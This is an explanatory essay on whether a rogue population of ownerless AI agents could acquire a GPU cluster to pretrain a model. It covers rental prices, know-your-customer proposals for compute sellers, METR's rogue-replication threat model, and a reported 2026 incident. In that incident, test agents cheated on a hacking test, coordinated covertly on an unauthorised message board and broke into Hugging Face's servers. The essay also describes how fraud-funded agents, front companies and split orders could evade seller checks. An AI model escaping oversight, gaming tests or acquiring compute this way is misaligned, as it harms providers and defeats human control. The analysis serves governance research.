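# Acquiring thousands of GPUs without a verified identity

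## What it takes to buy a pretraining cluster, and what an identity check is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Companies and universities build these models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple multiplications at once. Building a capable model from scratch takes thousands of connected GPUs running for weeks or months. Few organisations own that many, so most developers rent them, and the provider has to decide how much to find out about a customer before granting access.

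That decision matters to people with different worries. Governments that restrict exports of the best chips want to know whether a forbidden customer is renting them from abroad. Some AI safety researchers worry about ownerless agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves and that no person or organisation controls or answers for. Many copies of such agents, keeping themselves running, would make up a rogue AI population. This population could presumably copy the model it already runs on, but to train a new and better one it would need a cluster, whose owner would want payment.

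### Why the GPUs need fast links

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of each next token (a word or part of one) with the actual token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the predictions. It then repeats the process with the next stretch. A serious run covers trillions of tokens.

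The hardware is usually counted in Nvidia H100s, data-centre GPUs that manufacturers mostly sell in servers of eight. A cluster is many such servers at one site, joined by a network (the interconnect) fast enough for all the GPUs to work on one training run.

The GPUs are linked partly because a large model doesn't fit on one machine. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training stored four bytes for each parameter, four for its gradient (used to adjust the parameter), and two each for two running averages based on past gradients. At twelve bytes per parameter, that comes to about 8 terabytes. The GPUs DeepSeek used have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so holding the model during training takes about a hundred of them, before it processes any text. The model is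 therefore split across machines, and each piece passes its output to the next.

DeepSeek-V3's design makes this worse. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which means that most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, and the software picks eight of them to process each token. The chosen experts may be spread across as many as four servers, so every token's data crosses the network and comes back at each of these layers. The engineers found that this traffic took about as long as the computation, which would have left the GPUs idle half the time, so they wrote their own scheduling software to run the transfers and the arithmetic simultaneously. Groups of GPUs that process different text also have to combine their adjustments to the model at every step, because otherwise their copies would diverge.

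GPUs in a training cluster exchange data much faster than ordinary internet connections allow. In the H100 cluster described in *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), each GPU can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours in the same server, counting both directions, while each network adapter between servers carries 50 gigabytes a second each way. The link between servers therefore has a ninth of the speed in each direction, but is still about 400 times as fast as a one-gigabit household line. Good links also let a cluster grow without much waste. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports spreading the training of one model over 32 times as many processors of the Aurora supercomputer, up to 12,288 GPU "tiles" (two tiles make one of its Intel GPUs), while keeping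 around 90 percent of the ideal speed-up. Methods for training over slow links exist, but developers normally shop for a block of connected GPUs in one place.

### The bill for 2,048 GPUs

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful reference point because DeepSeek published its training figures. The company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. At eight GPUs per server, that is 256 servers. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour), with 2.664 million for pretraining and the rest for later stages. Divided over 2,048 GPUs, the total is just under 57 days, which is consistent with the company's statement that pretraining took less than two months.

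The GPU-hours reported for DeepSeek-V3 are believable, although *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted the figures. The same paper compares them with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed similarly or worse but took eleven times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million) on better chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate the GPU-hours needed to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, and gets about 2.5 million, 10 percent below the reported figure. The formulas describe a simpler kind of model, so the close match is probably partly luck, but it still supports the reported GPU-hours. The reported cost of $5.576 million deserves more caution because it assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and leaves out all earlier research and trial runs. A buyer trying to repeat the result would also have to pay for some failures.

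The same block of time has no single price at the end of 2026. S&P Global Energy says it now publishes daily price assessments for rented GPUs because comparable capacity is hard to price across providers and contracts. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October rate of $2.74 per GPU-hour from an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. At that rate, 2.8 million GPU-hours cost about $7.7 million. Advertised prices are higher. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median H100 rate without a commitment at $3.92 in November, which brings the total to about $11 million. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists prepaid blocks of H100 time on Amazon's cloud at $5.97 per GPU-hour, for a total of nearly $17 million.

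These totals are somewhat optimistic, because few providers in early 2026 would rent out 2,048 connected GPUs for exactly 57 days. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described capacity without a commitment as sold out for every type of GPU, and one-year H100 contracts as rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. The shortage has continued, and in November Nvidia's interim chief executive said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of its older chips had agreed to pay up to double their original rate (Observer, *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, 2026). Renting 2,048 GPUs for a year at $2.35 an hour each costs about $42 million. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* assumes that renters on such terms pay 25% in advance, which would be $10.5 million, more than the whole two-month bill at the October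 index price.

The buyer also needs a site with enough electricity. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU H100 server at roughly 10 kilowatts under full load, so 256 servers draw about 2.6 megawatts. With network equipment and cooling, the site needs perhaps 3 to 3.5 megawatts, about as much as 2,500 American homes use on average. That is a small load for a data centre but far more than a garage's electrical supply can provide.

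### Three sizes of cluster

The 2,048-GPU run is in the middle of a very wide range. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments considering building their own models, lists the hardware used to train a number of published models, and the table below shows a few of them. The table uses a price of $2.74 an hour for every chip, which is only roughly right for the H200 (a later, more expensive relative of the H100), and calculates the days as if every GPU ran without a break.

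| Model | GPUs | GPU-hours | Days | Rent at $2.74 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-SEA-LION 9B (further training of an existing model) | 8 H100 | 1,350 | 7 | $3,700 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1,024 H100 | 1.38 million | 56 | $3.8 million | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 2.79 million | 57 | $7.6 million | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Apertus 70B | 4,096 H200 | about 6 million | 61 | $16 million | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |

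Tens of GPUs are enough to adapt someone else's model or pretrain a small one. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model of about 2 billion parameters that was trained on RTX 5090 gaming cards for less than $5,090, which a private person can afford.

The runs in the other three rows each used a few thousand GPUs. Olmo comes from an American non-profit institute and Apertus from Swiss public institutions, so a well-funded laboratory or a mid-sized company could afford a run of this size. All three runs work out to about two months, probably because teams with bigger jobs tend to look for bigger clusters rather than wait a year. Llama 3.1, for example, would have taken 21 months on 2,048 GPUs.

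Above that is the frontier developer with a hundred thousand GPUs or more. For the strongest models of 2026 there seems to be no published count of the GPUs in a single pretraining run, so the evidence is indirect. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a newsletter essay from May, calls a cutting-edge model a multi-billion-dollar proposition and counts five companies that have been able to spend so much. That sum presumably includes research as well as the final run. Another newsletter, Planet Earth and Beyond's *This Should Pop The AI Bubble*, relates that Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to rent 222,000 GPUs to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and 110,000 to Google for $920 million. The two leases add up to well over the 230,000 GPUs that the same newsletter gives as xAI's last verifiable total, from September 2025, so the numbers are good for an order of magnitude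 and little else. They also leave open how many of the GPUs work on training and how many answer users' questions. (Analysts who compare fleets of mixed chips convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.)

A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's no longer produces a frontier model. In late 2024 it produced one that its makers could compare with the best closed models. Two years later it produces a good second-tier model, perhaps a better one than the raw GPU-hours suggest, because training methods keep improving. The largest clusters hardly matter for hidden buyers, because a seller who leases out a hundred thousand GPUs has only a handful of possible customers and knows them all by name. Purchases of a few thousand dollars may go through without anyone checking the buyer. The dispute is mainly about clusters between these extremes,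 with a few thousand GPUs.

### What a seller can know about a buyer

There are three main ways to obtain GPUs. A customer can rent them from a cloud company that owns the machines and runs the network, either a neocloud or one of the large general clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A customer can also rent through a compute marketplace, which matches renters with GPUs from many suppliers. Some marketplaces accept cryptocurrency. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* quotes $2.73 an hour for an H100 on one marketplace, Akash, about the same as the neocloud index. The third way is to buy servers and find a building for them.

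Buying is the expensive way to get a cluster. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive*, a guide by a seller of computing power, prices an eight-GPU H100 system at $400,000 or more, so 256 of them cost over $100 million before cabling. In China, *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, by the price-reporting firm SMM, recorded an offer of 3.4 million yuan for one H100 server in September 2026, equal to 40 months of the highest rent in the Yangtze delta. SMM warns that one quote is weak evidence about the market. Still, a buyer planning a single two-month run has good reason to rent.

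In each case the seller may ask who the customer is, and "verified" can mean very different things. A working e-mail address shows that a person or program reads the inbox. A payment card shows a little more, since a bank has usually identified the cardholder, but the seller learns mainly that the charge went through. A cryptocurrency payment may involve no such check. A passport or other official document ties the account to one person. The seller can ask a business customer for its entry in a government company register, its address and the names of its directors, which establish that the company exists and who signs for it.

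The deepest level of identity check looks past the company to its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Banks have had to identify this person for years as part of know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending these checks to sellers of computing power. They use the definition in an American financial rule, under which a beneficial owner is any individual who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 percent of it. The seller would collect each owner's full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number. It would then compare these self-reported details with government registers to verify the owner's identity.

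Egan and Heim suggested initially limiting these checks to customers using at least as much computation as went into GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Outside estimates put that at around 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, while DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24, so the yardstick cluster would have fallen well below the threshold. Egan and Heim foresaw this problem in general terms and recommended regular reviews, with a lower threshold if training became more efficient.

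Buyers can hide their identity in different ways, and a check that stops one may not stop another. An anonymous buyer gives no real name, so the seller knows only that there is an account and money. A seller stops this buyer by requiring a registered company and actually checking the registration.

A front company gets past that stage because it is a real company, with directors and a bank account, that buys in its own name for someone who stays out of sight. Asking for the beneficial owner may expose the arrangement if the hidden party owns the company, but a front can also truly belong to the person who signs the papers and pass the computing power on. Egan and Heim would therefore also have the seller ask what the GPUs are for, look into anyone to whom the customer sublets them, and monitor whether usage fits the stated purpose.

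An ownerless agent differs from an anonymous account or a front company because there is no person behind it whom an investigator could, even in principle, find. The question "which individual controls this company?" has no true answer, so an honest application fails at the last level. Egan and Heim mention the possibility in a footnote, imagining an AI model that spreads like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They propose making sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. If sellers held to that, such an agent would need a person or a company to sign for it, and it would then look to the seller like any other customer with a front.

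## Three views on whether buying GPUs would stop a rogue AI population

People disagree on whether having to buy computing power would stop an ownerless AI agent that has money. Some researchers expect a rogue AI population to get GPUs somehow, because many people sell them and some sellers barely check who is buying. Others think governments could block the purchases fairly easily, since a large order is hard to miss and a cloud company can cut off a customer. Since the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test broke into another company's computers, a few prominent people have warned that rogue agents would break into computers to take computing power rather than buy it.

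These positions conflict less than they seem to, because their holders have different amounts of hardware in mind, and some are thinking about running an existing model while others are thinking about training a new one.

### No decisive barrier

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, published the most detailed case that buying GPUs would not stop a rogue AI population in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. In its scenario, a capable model's weights get out, for instance through theft or open release. Copies of the model then earn money, buy GPUs to run more copies, and hide well enough that the authorities can't remove them all. METR's researchers looked for a step that would force such a population to stop growing, and found no decisive one.

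In METR's example, the agents get their money from "business e-mail compromise", a crime in which a fraudster poses as a manager or a supplier and persuades a company to send a payment. METR estimated that agents with 5 percent of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its researchers thought that an agent without legal standing could probably still get GPUs, through front companies or by buying consumer graphics cards. The agents would then spread their hardware over many small sites, and the researchers expected competent agents to keep most of these sites hidden.

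METR's researchers disagreed about how far this would go, and in particular about whether rogue agents would ever pass 10,000 H100-equivalents. The revenue estimate doesn't settle the question. At the October 2026 index rate of $2.74 per GPU-hour, 10,000 H100s cost about $240 million a year, so a population earning "hundreds of millions" could just about afford them if it had few other expenses and its victims didn't become more careful.

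Segerie (2024) had made a blunter version of the argument six months earlier, in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. In his example, a GPU costs a dollar an hour, and an agent that reliably earns more than that can pay for a second copy of itself, which can pay for a third. Segerie expected the population to level off eventually, but he thought that by then humans would find it almost impossible to remove, because it would only have to survive in one place to spread again.

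One reader objected that companies would run the same sort of agent legally, and that competition between them would push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the GPUs. An ownerless agent would then earn only enough to keep running at its current size. This seems right for honest work, but it applies less to fraud, which is how the agents METR describes get their money.

Segerie and METR were writing about running copies of a finished model, which takes much less hardware in one place than training does. Commenters discussed this under Segerie's post on the web forum LessWrong, and Ngo's *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies* reproduces many of their comments. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that the weights of a powerful model might take up 5 terabytes even after compression. Eight to twelve H100 servers, or 64 to 96 GPUs, can hold that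 much in memory. Greenblatt thought an ordinary data-centre network might be fast enough to link them.

A rough calculation in the same discussion assumed a model twice as large, running on 20 servers connected by links that carry one gigabyte a second. Each token sends only about 32 kilobytes across each link, so the links could carry at most 30,000 tokens a second. At half that rate, the GPUs would run at 20 to 25 percent of their maximum arithmetic speed. The calculation's author called this borderline but thought it would probably work.

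On those numbers, 10,000 H100s would make about sixty separate installations of 160 GPUs each, which wouldn't need to be connected to each other. If police found one and shut it down, the population would lose less than 2 percent of its computing power. Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote METR's analysis, had something like this in mind when he compared rogue agents to insurgencies and hacker networks, which governments have often failed to eliminate even with a lot of resources.

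The population would lose most of these advantages if it pretrained a new model. Sixty scattered installations can't easily train one model together, so it would need a single cluster like DeepSeek-V3's. Such a cluster needs around 3 megawatts, while the servers for one copy of Greenblatt's model draw roughly 100 kilowatts. Consumer graphics cards are a poor substitute because they lack the cluster's fast links. Anyone who found the site and cut its power would stop the whole run. Training software regularly saves the unfinished model, so the agents could resume, but only after finding another such cluster.

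Money becomes less of a problem, though. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's costs about 3 percent of the yearly bill for 10,000 H100s. If METR is even roughly right about the revenue, a rogue population could pay for pretraining long before it reached the size METR's authors disagreed about. It would still have to find somebody willing to provide a block of 2,048 connected GPUs.

### The purchase can be policed

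Egan and Heim start by distinguishing selling a chip from renting it out. Once an exporter has shipped a chip, nobody can take it back or control what the new owner does with it. A cloud company keeps the chip and can cut the customer off at any time. Because it bills by the chip-hour, it also knows how much each customer uses and can convert that into total computation. It can therefore see when a customer is approaching a threshold and ask for identification before the customer reaches it, without looking at the customer's data.

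They expected such a scheme to be cheap because it would affect only a small number of customers at a small number of providers. They named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples of the companies with the most advanced computing power. They also listed signs that should make a provider report a customer to the government, including money with no clear source. A provider might require the customer to explain the money to keep access, and an agent funded by invoice fraud would have trouble doing so.

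Heim, Egan and several colleagues developed the idea in a 2024 report, *Governing Through the Cloud*. They wanted cloud companies to keep records for regulators, verify what customers do and enforce rules against customers who break them. They also argued that information these companies mostly already have can reveal whether a customer is training a large model or only running one. Egan and Heim had been more guarded in 2023, pointing out that cloud companies sell privacy and that some of their products make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. They suggested looking at the type of cluster and how its GPUs are networked, which the customer normally specifies in the order. This is a good signal of pretraining because it requires a fast network, which the customer has to ask for.

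American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting large sums to stay under that threshold, and Congress made that a crime. Egan and Heim expected buyers of computing power to avoid a threshold in the same way, by dividing a project into smaller ones. They wanted providers to share information about customers, although American antitrust law may restrict this when the providers are competitors.

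Splitting an order among sellers works much better for running copies than for pretraining. An agent that only wants to run more copies can rent 160 GPUs from each of thirteen sellers and lose nothing. If it wants to pretrain, the same money buys thirteen small clusters that can't easily work together.

A rule for GPU sellers could easily go unenforced and mostly ignored in its first years, as the reporting rules for banks did. According to Egan and Heim, regulators didn't enforce those rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

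The assumption that only a few companies matter is out of date. SemiAnalysis's *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, from October 2024, named four neocloud giants (Crusoe, Nebius, Lambda Labs and CoreWeave) and a couple of dozen newer firms with little capacity and little experience of running data centres. None of the four giants was among Egan and Heim's examples. When SemiAnalysis later launched its ratings of GPU clouds, it put the number of sellers at more than a hundred. Many of these are probably too small to have 2,048 connected GPUs for rent, so presumably far fewer could supply a pretraining cluster, but there are still too many for a regulator to bring together in one meeting.

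Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the main defender of policing in the LessWrong discussion. He granted that the authorities would have trouble stopping rogue agents from earning money through crime, but thought that paying for computing power was "relatively easy to stop". He argued that a population is easier to detect the more copies it has at work, and that once it spends millions of dollars on GPUs it is in effect a large criminal organisation, which the police have many ways of finding. He thought superintelligent AI could manage all of this, so he limited his argument to agents of roughly human ability or slightly above it.

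Greenblatt doubted that the purchase would be easy to stop. He replied to Ngo that to keep agents from running copies, governments would have to control everyone who buys or rents a few eight-GPU servers, and a great many people do. Wijk agreed. He said that large numbers of GPUs are untracked and that he could rent some of them himself with hardly any check. He thought agents could get the rest through human helpers or front companies. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, he expected some other country to keep looser ones. Another participant said they had just rented three eight-GPU H100 servers without any identity check.

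That makes 24 GPUs, and Wijk limited his claim to operations of modest size. He did not think that rogue agents could get 5 percent of the world's GPUs or compete with a well-funded lawful company. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers and sellers handled newer GPUs more carefully. He and Ngo agreed that rogue agents would lose a contest for hardware, but disagreed about whether anyone could get rid of them.

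A pretraining cluster falls between their positions. It is far larger than the rentals the doubters had in mind. But 2,048 GPUs are less than 1 percent of xAI's fleet alone, so rogue agents could lose access to nearly the whole supply and still find enough for a second-tier model, as long as one seller supplied them in a single block. Neither Ngo's argument nor Wijk's rules this out. Ngo's point about detection is stronger here than for scattered servers, because a buyer of 2,048 connected GPUs has to deal with a company that will want to know whether it will be paid.

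Ngo and Greenblatt also disagreed about whether a second-tier model would matter. Ngo thought that rogue agents would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improved their models to stay relevant, and he didn't expect them to manage it with far fewer GPUs. Greenblatt was more worried about a scenario where the laboratories slow down because AI has become dangerous, which would give a rogue population the chance to catch up. Ngo answered that a world capable of pausing AI development could also easily throttle rogue agents. Greenblatt thought this was about 60 percent likely to be true, which he didn't find very reassuring.

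Egan and Heim described sellers under a rule that did not yet exist, while METR's researchers and Wijk described sellers as they found them in 2024, so both accounts could be accurate. Egan and Heim also said they were concerned with training and had left out the computing power needed to run models, which was METR's worry. Egan and Heim's case is fairly convincing for pretraining alone, though it depends on sellers doing the checks.

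### Agents would take the GPUs

In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI companies OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, posted a warning about neoclouds on X. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* quotes him as writing that they have limited cybersecurity and that the next agents to go rogue will "try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". He urged neoclouds to strengthen their defences and asked companies with strong cybersecurity models to help them. If he is right, checks on customers would not stop these agents, because they would break into a neocloud instead of renting its GPUs.

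ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a swarm of AI agents could be six to twelve months from being able to take over the internet. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, imagines an AI system contacting an outside cloud provider and finding some way to run there, beyond its developer's control. That could mean theft, trickery or an ordinary purchase. Donald Hobson had gone furthest, suggesting in the comments under Segerie's post that rogue agents might have more computing power than the laboratories, because the laboratories try to stay within the law and a really good hacker could perhaps take over 90 percent of the internet. But most machines on the internet would be useless for pretraining.

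There is decent evidence for Sutskever's premise. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that they tested 32 clusters from 25 providers and found quite a few simple security flaws, which the providers have since fixed or confirmed they are fixing.

AI agents have also broken into a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk's summary of the findings by METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other, and 700 of them joined the attack. The attack grew out of the agents' efforts to cheat on a hacking test, so it shows that agents can carry out a joint intrusion over several days,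 but it is weak evidence that they would go after GPUs.

Some security experts draw more limited conclusions from the case. According to an article in ETV Bharat, Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that the test environments had extremely lax security and that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the attack an example of negligence. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking into or out of a system, which AI agents have now done, from a full escape, which he considers still hypothetical but perhaps near.

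If agents did get control of 2,048 GPUs at a neocloud, somebody would very likely be paying for those GPUs already, at around $135,000 a day at the index rate. GPU capacity has been scarce all year, and CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has signed contracts for $104.2 billion of future revenue, about ten years' worth at its second-quarter pace. Some of those contracts are for data centres that CoreWeave hasn't built yet, and on any given day some servers are idle between customers or waiting for repair. But few providers in this market would leave 256 connected servers unused for two months.

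A customer whose training run suddenly stopped would complain within hours. The agents might instead leave the customer's work running and use only the spare capacity, but that would still slow the work down, and companies that spend this much on training watch its speed closely. The agents would also have to get past the customer's own defences, since frontier laboratories tend to rent whole machines and, as Nanos and colleagues explain, generally give the neocloud's staff only limited access to them.

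The July attack gives some idea of how long intruders can last. According to Nanos and colleagues' timeline, the agents started attacking Hugging Face on July 9, and the company detected and contained the attack on July 13. Running 2,048 GPUs for four days gives about 197,000 GPU-hours, or 7 percent of what DeepSeek-V3's training took. To finish the whole training run in four days, the agents would have to seize about 29,000 GPUs, and more people would notice the loss.

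OpenAI took much longer to notice activity on its own systems. Its agents began using an internal server as a message board on May 12, and the company found out 53 days later, on July 4. DeepSeek-V3's training took only slightly longer than that. But OpenAI discovered the board only after the agents had used the server so heavily that it failed, and messages use very little computing power compared with pretraining, which would run on every available GPU day and night.

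Seizure therefore looks like a plausible way to run more copies, the only use Sutskever mentions in his warning. Copies can start quickly on whatever machines are available and move elsewhere when someone removes them. Seizure looks like a poor way to pretrain a model, with one possible exception. An AI agent that works inside a developer's own fleet may have permission to start jobs, and in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs or more, a job using 2,048 of them takes up about 2 percent of the total at most. Sourbut lists insider infiltration as a separate kind of rogue activity, also hypothetical for now. Checks on cloud customers would not catch it, because the owner of the GPUs would be running the agent.

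Agents good enough to hold a cluster for two months would also have an easier option. One reply to Ngo pointed out that skilled hackers could simply steal the leading laboratories' progress. Copying a 5-terabyte model at one gigabyte a second takes less than an hour and a half, and the thieves would have a better model than they could train on 2,048 GPUs.

### Where the views part

For an agent that has money and wants to pretrain, the purchase is still the step to examine, and the disagreement about it rests on a few factual questions. One is what sellers currently require of customers. Wijk and the participant with the three servers were talking about small rentals, and a neocloud may treat an order for 256 servers very differently, whether or not the law requires it to. Compute marketplaces that take cryptocurrency might let the agent avoid the neoclouds, but they would only help with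 pretraining if they can supply thousands of connected GPUs at one site.

METR's and Wijk's arguments both rely on front companies. Prosecutions of chip smugglers give some idea of how much hardware a front company can buy and how long it lasts, but smugglers are people who can sign contracts, answer the phone and attend meetings. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion noted that ordinary AI projects are easier to track because they need employees. An ownerless agent might have fewer people who could expose it, but that could also leave it with nobody to sign contracts. Tests of self-replication offer some evidence of how much an agent can do without human help.

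Egan and Heim's position also depends on agents needing a single site for pretraining. If agents could pretrain on scattered GPUs, they could split their orders and train on the small hidden installations that METR described. The law has also changed since 2023. For a buyer of 2,048 GPUs, it matters whether the law requires the seller to look for a beneficial owner, and whether an order of that size would trigger that duty.

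## What neoclouds, large clouds and resellers ask of a customer

Sellers of computing power ask for more as an order grows. An account and a way to pay can be enough to rent a few GPUs, but a customer who wants a few thousand usually signs a multi-year contract and often pays part of the price in advance. Most published requirements protect the seller's income or its stock of available GPUs, and identifying the customer is largely a side effect.

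### A few GPUs by the hour

Nebius, one of the larger neoclouds, offers new customers up to 32 H100s or H200s immediately, without approval, a conversation with a salesperson or a minimum commitment, according to its *Self-service AI clusters*. Customers sign up and enter billing details, but anyone who needs a lot of GPUs from the start has to fill in a request form, as Nebius explained when it raised its limits.

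Such a limit is called a quota, and it mainly serves to ration GPUs. Nebius wrote in 2024 that quotas keep new users from taking too many resources for testing, and that its technical support could raise them on request. A quota also gives the seller a chance to look at a customer before the order gets large, but the employee who handles the request may only check whether enough GPUs are free.

Quotas also limit how much a seller can lose to a customer who doesn't pay. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, the company normally bills customers without a long contract at the end of each month for the hours they used, so they can use up to a month of computing before they are billed. At October's index price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, 32 H100s running for 30 days cost about $63,000. For 2,048 H100s, the unpaid bill would be about $4 million, so a seller would want to know more about the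 customer first, even if it had no interest in AI safety or export rules.

Some sellers involve a person much earlier. The American cloud company DigitalOcean does not let customers order "bare metal" GPUs through its website or by software. (Bare metal means a whole physical server, without the software that clouds use to divide a machine among customers.) According to DigitalOcean's *Bare Metal GPUs Limits*, these customers arrange the price and deployment with the sales team.

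The participant in the LessWrong discussion rented three H100 servers without an identity check. That was probably ordinary, since three servers is below the limit at which Nebius now asks for approval.

### A reserved cluster of some hundreds

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells short reservations of connected GPUs called Capacity Blocks. The customer picks a start date and a length of time. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* lists the limits as 64 instances (rented servers) per block, 182 days, and a start date no more than eight weeks away. Amazon's full-size H100 instance has eight GPUs, so one block can contain up to 512 of them.

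A customer can hold up to 256 instances across several blocks, or 2,048 H100s, the same number of GPUs that DeepSeek used. In principle, a customer could therefore reserve a cluster of the size at issue from one of the world's largest clouds for two months, without a multi-year contract.

The limits vary by region, and Amazon can only sell blocks it has free. The network may also be an obstacle. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, Amazon places the instances in a block close together on a fast network. But separate blocks might end up in different places, and a customer with four blocks of 64 instances would then have four clusters of 512 GPUs rather than one of 2,048.

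AWS charges the whole price up front and cancels the reservation if the payment hasn't gone through within twelve hours, or sooner if the block is about to start. Reservations longer than two weeks come in whole weeks, so a 57-day training run needs a 63-day reservation. For 2,048 H100s, that would cost about $18.5 million at the $5.97 per GPU-hour that IntuitionLabs lists for these blocks. Few payment cards have a limit that high. A customer would probably have to arrange the payment with Amazon or a bank beforehand, and such a large order from a new account would presumably prompt a phone call anyway.

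Neoclouds have tended to ask for longer commitments on clusters of this size. Nebius' 2024 price list, *The ultimate cloud for AI explorers*, limited reserved prices to customers who took at least 64 H100s for one or three years. They paid $2.94 per GPU-hour for one year or $2.12 for three. Customers could avoid the commitment by paying about $3.54, at least while there were GPUs left to rent that way.

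### Several thousand GPUs for months

CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the GPUs. The contracts run for one to six years, and at the end of 2025 they averaged about five years, weighted by size. Customers often pay part of the price in advance.

Renting 2,048 H100s for five years at the October index price would cost about $246 million. If the customer paid 25 percent in advance, as SemiAnalysis assumes for one-year contracts, the first payment would be around $61 million. A two-month training run uses only 3 percent of that time, so a seller used to five-year contracts might not find a two-month order worth the trouble at ordinary prices.

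Some contracts require much more in advance. IREN, a Bitcoin mining company that is becoming a neocloud, told investors in November that it had signed a five-year contract under which the customer prepays about 90 percent of what the GPUs cost IREN to buy (Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*). On those terms, a customer renting 256 H100 servers that cost the seller $400,000 each would prepay about $92 million.

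Shorter contracts are also available, but they cost more. IREN earns $22 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment on its five-year deals, and more than $40 million on a shorter contract. The servers in a 2,048-GPU H100 cluster draw about 2.6 megawatts, so renting them for 57 days at the higher rate would cost around $16 million. That is close to Amazon's price, although IREN's contracts may be for newer GPUs, and a "shorter" contract could still last a year or more.

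A customer ordering thousands of GPUs has to sign a contract. For example, CoreWeave and OpenAI signed a master services agreement in May 2025, which sets the general terms. In September they added an order form under which OpenAI committed to pay up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031. CoreWeave's annual report names the customer as OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the legal entities in OpenAI's group. A seller needs the customer's legal name to send invoices and, if necessary, to sue.

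This requirement excludes anonymous accounts but not front companies. It also reveals little about who owns the customer, because a contract is just as enforceable against a company with a hidden owner, as long as the company has money.

The seller and its lenders therefore have a strong reason to find out whether the company has money. CoreWeave pays for its data centres mainly with loans secured on its hardware and on the payments its customers have promised. It says it has been able to borrow more cheaply partly because many of its customers have strong credit. A five-year promise from an unknown company with no accounts to show would be worth much less to a bank than the same promise from Meta, which initially committed to pay CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion through 2031.

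### Whether paying in advance is enough

Full prepayment would remove most of these concerns. A seller who has been paid doesn't need to see the customer's accounts, ask for a guarantee or worry about whether the customer will still exist next year. Prepayment also satisfies the seller's lenders, because cash is better security than a promise to pay. Customers already pay for Amazon's Capacity Blocks in full upfront. At IREN's Mackenzie site, prepayments and loans together covered more than the cost of the GPUs.

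The customer then bears the credit risk and has to trust the seller to deliver. PYMNTS, a news site about payments, advises finance chiefs to look into a neocloud's debts and ask whether the promised GPUs are already in place or depend on construction that it has yet to finance. Kulp, a reporter at IT Brew, cites bank data that put the chance of a neocloud defaulting within a year at 4.8 percent. Over a two-month rental, the risk would be under 1 percent. A default would be particularly bad for a hidden buyer, because recovering any money would probably mean filing a claim as a named creditor.

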